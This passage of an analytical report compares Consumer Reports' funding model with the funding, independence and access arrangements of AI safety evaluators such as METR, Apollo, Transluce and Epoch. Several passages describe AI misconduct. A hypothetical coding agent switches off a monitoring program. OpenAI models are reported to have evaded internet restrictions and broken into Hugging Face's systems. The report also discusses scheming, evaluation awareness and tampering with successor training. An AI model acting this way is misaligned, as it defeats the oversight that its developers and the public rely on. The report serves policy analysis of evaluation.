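Consumers Union and Consumers' Research both tested products and sold the results to subscribers, so subscriptions alone cannot explain why Consumers Union lasted. Consumers' Research, which a conservative publisher bought in 1981, is now a conservative campaign group with revenue of about $9 million.

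### How the rules work

Consumer Reports sends anonymous shoppers to buy products in ordinary stores, and it refuses free samples. Manufacturers therefore cannot supply hand-picked products or shut the testers out the way Facebook shut out the NYU researchers. According to Consumer Reports' *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*, the organisation spends $33 million a year on testing in 63 laboratories. It tested more than 2,300 products and services in its 2025 financial year, at an average of about $14,000 each.

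The ban on advertising keeps Consumers Union's income independent of the companies it rates. A car maker that bought advertisements could threaten to withdraw them after a bad review. No single subscriber has comparable power, since the average member brought in only about $39 in 2023. Subscribers also want accurate ratings because they use them to decide how to spend their own money. They therefore supply both the income and an audience able to act on the findings, a combination TRUSTe never achieved.

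Members also elect the board of directors, but this is a limited check. Under Consumer Reports' *Our Bylaws* (2025), the existing board chooses the slate of candidates and 100 members are enough for a quorum, so a member's main power is to cancel.

Consumers Union kept careful records of how it tested each product so that it could defend itself if a company sued. The fourth rule barred companies from using its ratings in their marketing, so they could not quote the praise without the criticism or pay to use a good score.

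### Paid recommendations

Consumer Reports has since relaxed that last rule. Around 2016 it began letting companies license whole articles for their own websites, according to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024). In 2020 it started a pilot scheme that let companies with highly rated products pay to display a "CR Recommended" mark in advertisements, and it made the scheme official in 2021. The advertisement must link to a summary of the product's strengths and faults. In Mouse Print's *Consumer Reports Relaxes Its Non-Commercialization Policy* (2024), a reader who had seen the mark in a Kia commercial thought it blatantly violated the old policy.

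The licence fee is a form of payment by the evaluated party, but a milder one than TRUSTe's. Consumer Reports chooses and buys the products before any licence is discussed, so a company cannot commission a test or avoid one by refusing to pay. The organisation still has a small reason to be generous, because only products with good scores can earn it a fee.

The licensing fees appear modest. Consumer Reports' *License the CR Recommended Mark*, a price list from the pilot, gives a price of $7,500 to $10,000 per model for six months. In 2024 the appliance maker LG listed 29 recommended products on its website. Licensing all of them for a year at the pilot's lowest rate would have cost $435,000, less than 0.2 percent of Consumer Reports' revenue. The organisation does not disclose what companies actually pay.

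It also collects a fee when a member buys a car through the dealer network TrueCar, and commissions when readers follow its links to shops such as Amazon and Walmart, according to Consumer Reports' *Commercial Service Partners*. These commissions reward it for encouraging people to buy something, but give it much less reason to favour a brand. Its audited accounts show $21.5 million from referral fees, licensing and similar income in 2023, about a tenth of its sales. Its fundraising page inaccurately describes it as "funded entirely by members and donors, not advertisers or corporations". Because it depends on trust, it would do better to publish the licensing figure.

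### The subversives list

The first serious attack came from Congress. J. B. Matthews, a senior official at Consumers' Research who had opposed the strikers, later worked for the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged communists. The committee treated Consumers Union as a communist front and named its head, Kallet, as a communist. It took the organisation off its list of fronts in 1954, after finding no current reason to keep it there.

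The accusation was damaging, but Consumers Union had no grant for the committee to cancel. Congress could close the Office of Technology Assessment with one budget decision, but to cut off Consumers Union's income it would have had to persuade tens of thousands of people to stop subscribing. Many more Americans subscribed after the Second World War, while the group was still on the list.

### Bose and Suzuki

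In 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found the statement false, because the listeners had heard the sound move along the wall between the two speakers. The engineer responsible testified that he had meant along the wall. The judge did not believe him, concluded that he must have known the statement was false, and awarded Bose damages.

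The judge had treated Bose as a public figure, so Bose had to prove "actual malice", as a company like X would have to in a libel suit. That meant showing that the publisher knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The proof had to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

An appeal court overturned the award, and in 1984 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. It held that appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice. The trial judge had disbelieved the engineer's explanation, but that did not prove the engineer had known his wording was wrong when he wrote it. The Court left open whether the actual malice rule should apply to criticism of products at all. Its decision still gave reviewers more protection against a hostile trial court, but it came fourteen years after Consumers Union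 published the review.

The Suzuki case was more awkward for Consumers Union. In 1988 its magazine rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it tipped during a sudden swerve to avoid an obstacle. Suzuki sued in 1996. A district judge ruled for Consumers Union without a trial, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling two to one and held that a jury should hear the case.

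The majority pointed to evidence that the testers had changed the course after the Samurai completed the original one without tipping, and that an editor had seemed eager to see it roll. Consumers Union defended the new course as a fair imitation of an emergency. The two sides settled in 2004 without payment, and Consumers Union said it had never meant to imply that the Samurai rolls over easily in routine driving.

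Records of a test protect a watchdog only to the extent that the test was sound. Much of Suzuki's evidence against Consumers Union came from the organisation's own records and film. Those records would have helped the defence if the testers had set the course and the standard for failure before they drove any car.

Consumers Union paid no damages in either case but spent years in court over both. It could afford this because its subscribers kept paying throughout. Media Matters, which depends on donors, laid off staff within a year of X's first suit.

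### The child-seat tests

Consumers Union's worst recent mistake came in January 2007, when it reported that most of the infant car seats it had tested performed badly in simulated crashes. An outside laboratory had run the tests, and the side impacts were supposed to represent a collision at 38 miles per hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, checked the work and found that the side-impact conditions matched a crash at more than 70. Consumers Union withdrew the report about two weeks after publishing it.

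A false alarm about child seats can do harm if it leads parents to stop trusting them. But the error came to light quickly because the seats were on sale and the regulator had the skill and equipment to test them too. If only one evaluator has access to a product, nobody else can test it and catch such a mistake.

### Present finances

Consumer Reports' *Financials* and its earlier accounts show a large organisation that is slowly losing members.

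| Year to 31 May | Members | Sales | Total revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5.3 million | $223.3m | $261.0m | $10.8m gain |
| 2023 | 4.97 million | $213.4m | $250.7m | $3.0m loss |
| 2024 | About 4.8 million | $210.0m | $246.5m | $17.5m loss |
| 2025 | 4.59 million | $208.3m | $244.4m | $0.2m gain |

Membership has fallen by about 13 percent in three years, although the organisation still advertises 5 million members. Donations, at $32.5 million in 2025, make up only part of the difference. The organisation returned to balance that year by cutting costs by $20 million.

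Consumers Union is in no immediate danger. Its net assets of $331 million would cover about 16 months of spending, and it has paid off its long-term debt. None of the failed watchdogs had comparable reserves. CPSR, at its peak, could not be sure of paying its staff. But income from many small payers stays stable only if new ones replace those who leave, and people can now get free product advice from a search engine or a chatbot.

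### Testing AI products

Consumer Reports has begun to test those chatbots, along with other AI products. In 2024 its researchers compared five chatbots' health and safety advice with that of its own experts and warned that some of the chatbots' advice was risky, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Consumer Reports* (2024). It later investigated six popular voice-cloning tools, which imitate a person's speech from a recording, and found that four lacked meaningful safeguards against cloning someone's voice without consent.

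Consumer Reports can use its own ratings to check AI tools' answers. When one of its writers used AI tools to shop for a car, Google's Gemini gave the Lexus GX a perfect reliability score of 100 and attributed it to Consumer Reports, which pointed out that the real score was 46.

The organisation also runs a chatbot, AskCR, which served more than 200,000 users during a ten-month trial, according to Consumer Reports' *Making Conversation*. The chatbot is a sensible way to keep readers who no longer want to study a ratings chart, but it means that Consumer Reports now competes with some of the products it reviews, a conflict of interest it never had when testing washing machines.

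Other consumer groups have used the same method. The British group Which? scored six AI tools on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Perplexity scored highest, at 71 percent, and Meta AI lowest, at 55 percent. ChatGPT, the most widely used, scored 64 percent.

In November 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of seven toys with built-in chatbots. Two gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One of the two, a $120 stuffed panda, listed ten places to look for knives in the house.

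Amazon, Walmart and Macy's quickly withdrew the flagged toys (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*), and Amazon now requires sellers of AI toys to get approval in advance (TechSpot, 2026, *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses*). The group needed no agreement with the makers, and the retailers could act on its findings without waiting for a regulator.

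### Where the model does not transfer

A watchdog that buys products anonymously can test them only once they are on sale. It cannot get hold of a powerful AI model that a company uses internally for months or shows only to a few selected customers. For some dangers, testing after release is too late. A manufacturer can recall a faulty kettle after a bad review, but withdrawing an AI model cannot undo the damage if it has already helped someone break into a hospital's network.

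Even after release, a buyer sees much less of an AI system than of a car. Testers can take a car apart, but a chatbot subscriber can read the system's answers without seeing its training data, its internal safeguards or the company's records of past failures. The company can also change the system overnight, so a rating may describe a version that no longer exists. The PIRG researchers found that the two toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, which a short test would have missed.

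Cost is another obstacle. Consumer Reports can spread the price of a test rig over dozens of washing machines and reuse it the next year. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack requires scarce specialists, who may have to build a harder test when the next model arrives.

The funding is probably the hardest part to copy. People pay for washing-machine ratings because they will own the machine. A reader who learns that an AI model could help a stranger make a weapon gains nothing by choosing a different model, since the stranger can still use the first one. Everyone benefits from that kind of test whether or not they paid for it, so few people have a reason to subscribe. Consumer Reports does spend some of its subscribers' money on advocacy and education, which benefit everyone. But when it had to cut costs in 2025, it cut spending on those programmes by a quarter and raised spending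 on content, which includes testing, by about 1 percent.

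## AI safety evaluators: who pays for them and who works there

AI safety evaluators cannot fund themselves through subscriptions as Consumer Reports does, so they rely on donations, contracts with the companies whose models they test, or both. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model, and finds that developers ran 68 percent of the evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments.

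### What the evaluators disclose

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It lists 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free tokens (units of model usage). METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that stopped supplying them would disrupt all of this work.

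METR was once open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes any gift made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

Transluce, another non-profit, evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from gifts from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. None came from the companies themselves. As of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if it discloses the payment. The policy also lets it accept computing credits.

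A company cannot cancel its employees' gifts the way a client can cancel a contract. But donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares could lose money if a damaging evaluation hurt Anthropic, leaving Transluce with poorer donors. The policy also counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so the 38 percent would exclude gifts from people who had left with valuable shares.

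Epoch AI is a non-profit that researches trends in AI and builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Its *Funders* page lists about $47.8 million in grants since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is about 96 percent of the donations for which the page gives an amount. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and aims to charge its partners at least as much as industry consultants would. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, arguing that gains would let it do more when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a small stake in the industry it measures. Transluce's policy forbids it from holding such assets.

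Apollo Research, which began in London, is best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, as Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains. This is payment by the evaluated party, the arrangement that gave TRUSTe a reason to be lenient. Apollo tries to limit the danger with four rules:

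- It refuses payment that depends on the result.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.
- Staff with a financial interest in an organisation may not evaluate it.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

None of these rules removes the hope of a repeat contract.

In January 2026 Apollo left the charity that handled its finances and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) gave growing demand for its evaluations as one reason. Apollo also set up a team to sell software that monitors AI agents. Product sales could make it less dependent on AI companies' fees, but they also give it a reason to emphasise how dangerous unmonitored agents are. By May it had three people in a new San Francisco office and planned to have more than ten by the end of the year. According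 to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluating current models had become its second priority, behind research on whether future models will scheme.

Much larger businesses are entering the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture, a consulting firm with hundreds of thousands of employees, as one of the company's evaluators alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is too big to depend on one evaluation contract, but in December 2025 the two companies had already announced a partnership to help large businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture therefore earns money from Claude's success while evaluating Anthropic. Another entrant, Alice, looks for weaknesses in models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, and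 has raised $140 million from investors led by Apax Digital, according to Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned it, but Epoch did not say so. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and said it had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2 percent. That day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

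Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors publicly complained that the mathematicians should have been told, because the benchmark might help make AI more capable. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, but accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train models on them.

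The secrecy mattered more than the payment because readers who knew about OpenAI's access could have discounted its December score. A developer that has seen the answers can gain an advantage even if it keeps a promise not to train on them, for instance by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Epoch showed some independence the following April, when it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent. That model and the test conditions differed from those in December, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated.

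Epoch now lists the commission on its funding page and promises to disclose any industry sponsorship or data access agreement. It also withheld some problems from OpenAI. It has continued to work for OpenAI, which paid in 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for a tool to check answers to a newer problem set, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of that set. Mathematicians had not solved its problems, so there were no solutions for a sponsor to see in advance.

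### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Arena began as a university project and became a company in 2025. Developers could privately test unreleased models there and choose which one to publish.

In 2025 Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Their simulations suggested that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points (recounted in Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). Part of such a gain is luck. Suppose a company submits 20 equally good variants, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points in either direction. The highest score will on average be about 19 points above the variants' true quality.

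Arena's operators called the study inaccurate. They said every developer was welcome to submit more models, so a company that tested fewer was not treated unfairly. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use.

The operators' reply is partly right, because variants differ in quality and part of the gain from picking the best one reflects a better model. But Arena could have published how many variants each company had tried without publishing their scores. Readers could then have treated the best of 27 attempts with more caution than a single one. Giving all companies the same permission to submit also favours those that can afford to train many variants.

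### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on rules of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of about a dozen groups, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent, and evaluators publish a completed checklist with their results. Its rules on independence include the following:

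- The company being evaluated must not control the evaluator through its organisation or its finances.
- The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.
- The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, such as shares held by staff or their spouses, or work for the company or its direct competitors.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on evaluators whose staff work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. The letter goes further than the control rule in AEF-1. It asks companies to use evaluators that they do not own or govern and with which they have no other significant commercial business. It also rejects payment that depends on the findings and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. More than 100 people signed, including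 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would probably break the condition on other business. The letter does not rule out donations from a company's employees, and a ban on them would have excluded Transluce.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026, published on 28 November) that the Forum's members only look independent. He describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

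Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021 and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR and Epoch AI both list as a donor. METR therefore accepts money recommended by a fund that an early Anthropic investor finances, though it refuses gifts even from junior Anthropic engineers. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, also invested in Anthropic early on.

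Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have transferred their shares to charitable vehicles. The donor then no longer profits personally, but the charity still has more to give away when the AI company does well, so an evaluator that depends on the charity's grants keeps an indirect interest in the company's success. He asks how the public would react if a charity with similar ties to BP and Shell funded the groups inspecting them.

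Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), came out on 3 December and examines AEF-1 itself. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not jobs they have just left, consulting they have finished or offers they are considering. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

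He cites three real cases. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic before its stock market flotation was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked there. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the checklist did not mention his old job. Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor in November 2026, had received an investment in 2025 from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement.

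Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of being invited back or donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The LessWrong essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* similarly describes evaluators as subordinates who need permission from AI companies to use their models.

The evaluators have answered some of this criticism. After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1, which led to his second post. METR had already faced questions in September, when *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that a lead investigator of an OpenAI security incident was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always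 been small and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluate models. METR has said it competes with AI companies for the same recruits because judging a company's safety arguments requires detailed knowledge of how its models are trained.

This is a good reason to hire former employees, but not to let them assess their former employer straight away. The problem would be easy to fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Transluce, Apollo and Epoch, though they did not sign on behalf of their employers.

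Bak-Coleman's examples are weaker evidence that these ties have changed any finding, and he offers no case where they did. The job talks at METR became public because METR disclosed them, so the general duty to disclose worked where the checklist question failed. His point about appearances is harder to dismiss. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. Many people probably would if the evaluator were negotiating for a job with the company.

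### A simulation of a captured evaluator

Dave and colleagues built a simulation of the AI industry because nobody can rerun the real one with a different kind of evaluator. The simulation contains six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 rounds, the developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers, the regulator and funders respond. Language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders in some runs, and fixed rules did in others.

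Dave and colleagues represented capture by making the evaluator a company that sells submissions. Developers could pay to enter up to ten versions of a model in each round and keep the best score. Paying also gave them early information about which skills a new benchmark would reward. Developers with rich parent companies received extra money to spend on submissions. Dave and colleagues compared these runs with matching runs that had an ordinary evaluator.

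They ran only two such pairs with language models. In both, the gap between a model's published score and how well it served customers widened, by an average of about 0.01 on the simulation's scale. The developers' average safety also fell slightly. The effect on competition was inconsistent. The market became less concentrated in the two language-model pairs but more concentrated on average across 30 rule-based runs. Chance could easily explain the change in the rule-based runs, which was small.

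The wider score gap follows almost directly from the design, because keeping the best of several noisy scores raises the published number without improving the model. Dave and colleagues also set the amount of early information a payment bought high enough for its effect to stand out from random variation. They removed the usual delay in reporting scores to see the extreme case. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a forecast.

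It also models only one kind of capture. The simulated evaluator sells extra attempts, as critics feared Arena would, but it never softens a finding to keep a client. It has no reputation to lose, and its staff do not look for jobs at the companies. The results are therefore very weak evidence about METR or Apollo. The project also illustrates how few donors the field has, since its acknowledgements include Schmidt Sciences and Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One lead author had a Microsoft fellowship.

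### Separating the payer from the evaluator

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a pooled fund that would let AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing who carries them out. The fund is for independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and their colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so groups like theirs could receive the money.

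Under their plan, a law would require companies to pay fees in advance, based on how much checking their products need. One body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. Companies could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

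Kalkar and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor for schools, built on a frontier model. Suppose its maker owes $500,000 a year. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts, and the amounts here are invented:

| Account | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | The evaluation itself | $325,000 |
| Protected reserve | Retests, replication and responses to incidents | $75,000 |
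| Shared methods and new entrants | Training and reusable tests | $40,000 |
| Public reporting | Published summaries of findings | $20,000 |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, audits and appeals | $40,000 |

Three evaluators submit plans. A selection committee rejects one evaluator because it has no experience in education, then chooses between the other two on past work as well as price. The winner receives $100,000 after collecting its data, $125,000 after delivering its evidence and $100,000 after submitting its final assessment. It finds that the tutor often gives wrong answers to pupils who write in Spanish. The developer, schools, teachers and parents each receive the findings in suitable detail. The reserve then pays for a retest, which neither the developer nor the first evaluator can veto.

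Now suppose the company had hired the evaluator directly, and the bad report cut the chance of renewing the contract from 90 to 40 percent. The evaluator would lose an average of $162,500 in income the next year by reporting honestly. Under the pooled fund, the company owes the same fee whatever the evaluator finds and has no vote on who does the next evaluation. The evaluator also earns no bonus for finding more faults, so it has no financial reason to exaggerate.

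The precedents are less similar than they look. Kalkar and colleagues draw on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which American companies must fund and which inspects the auditors of company accounts. But those companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the pooled fees support only the inspectors. Drug makers' fees likewise support the Food and Drug Administration, a regulator. The pollution experiment in Gujarat is a better test, because the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. They also rechecked some of the auditors' readings and later rewarded accuracy, so the pool alone may not explain the improvement. Rechecking a smokestack reading is also much easier than rechecking an AI evaluation, because Kalkar and colleagues admit that AI evaluation does not yet have accepted standards.

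A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts. The trust employs the board members, so Meta cannot simply dismiss them, but the board still needs Meta to keep adding money.

A compulsory fund would not stop evaluators from hoping for jobs at AI companies, and those companies could still be slow to provide information. It would also make many evaluators depend on one source of money. If legislators abolished the fee, those evaluators could all lose their income at once, as the Office of Technology Assessment did when Congress stopped funding it. Keeping some donations alongside the fund would reduce that risk, provided that evaluators disclosed donors' stakes in AI companies.

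## AI safety evaluators: what they may see and publish

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still depends on them for access. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, read its training records or question the people who built it unless the company agrees. Since 2023 companies have gradually given a few evaluators more access, and by November 2026 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire had made agreements to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. These agreements also limit what the evaluators can tell the public.

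### Four levels of access

| Level | What the evaluator can examine | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The system that any customer can use | What can users do with it, including malicious ones? |
| Model shortly before release | A late version, usually through a remote connection | Is this model too dangerous to release? |
| Internal documents and models | Private risk reports, and models that only the company uses | Does the company's own safety argument hold up? |
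| Staff embedded in the company | Internal systems, logs and employees | Do the company's safeguards work in daily practice? |

Suppose that in March a company's coding agent, running on an unfinished model, switches off a monitoring program to finish a task. Engineers retrain the model, and the company releases it in June. A customer who tests it then finds nothing wrong, and an evaluator who tests a late version in May probably doesn't either. An evaluator who reads the company's private risk report learns about the incident only if the company included it. An embedded evaluator can search the agent's logs and talk to the engineers.

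Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models before release. It says the GPT-5 testers looked at dangers including scheming, hacking and help with laboratory work. The team that tested GPT-4, which was then part of the Alignment Research Center and later became METR, wrote that it could not reliably judge the released model without testing the final version and fine-tuning it (training it further on particular tasks). In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR later described this early work as informal piloting.

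In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, so METR could comment on what the public version left out. That May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to show much about risk. A review of company documents can expose a bad argument, but it is much less likely to reveal something missing from them, because the company chooses which documents to provide.

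Also in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally. METR could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR gave each company a private report, and each company had a say in which of its non-public evidence METR could publish.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedding as access to a company's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, usually in the company's own offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. METR first tried embedding in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise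 at OpenAI, where it worked with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and also found new vulnerabilities.

### Why evaluators want more than the final model

In January 2025 METR argued that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk. In 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No customer had used those models yet, so a test just before release would have come too late.

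Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests fall short. First, some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Third, tests are subject to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently.

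Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because AI companies pay it for evaluations and embedding would give it more work. The reasoning is still sound, since nobody can learn from a finished model whether employees ignored an alarm six months earlier.

But working on site does not guarantee useful access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

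### The pledges of September 2026

After the break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms but did not make the same commitment.

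The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions for embedding the same month, and OpenAI set out its own terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is standard practice for security flaws, because publishing a gap in a monitoring system before anyone closes it could help an attacker. But without a deadline, a company could postpone bad news indefinitely.

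On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It presented them as a way of meeting its separate commitments under the White House Accord. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this may well be true, but points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI left out Altman's stronger pledge, and fears that it is retreating from that pledge.

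### The agreements compared

| Evaluator and company | Team and length | Subject | Contact with employees | What the company can remove | Can the evaluator describe the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | About 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Yes |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert human control | Pre-approved employees; others after Apollo informs OpenAI | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Yes |
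| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unknown | What happens inside models during training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| METR at OpenAI | Unknown | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Team size unknown, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None listed in its terms | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Yes |

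In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within the run it examines. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their raw chains of thought. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal will at least cause OpenAI some embarrassment. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee, and it must approve each member of Transluce's team. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and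 Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Much of the case for embedding is that models can be dangerous before release, but Transluce cannot tell the public what it learns about those models. The committee will receive the complete findings and has far more power than the public to act on them, but it oversees the company being assessed.

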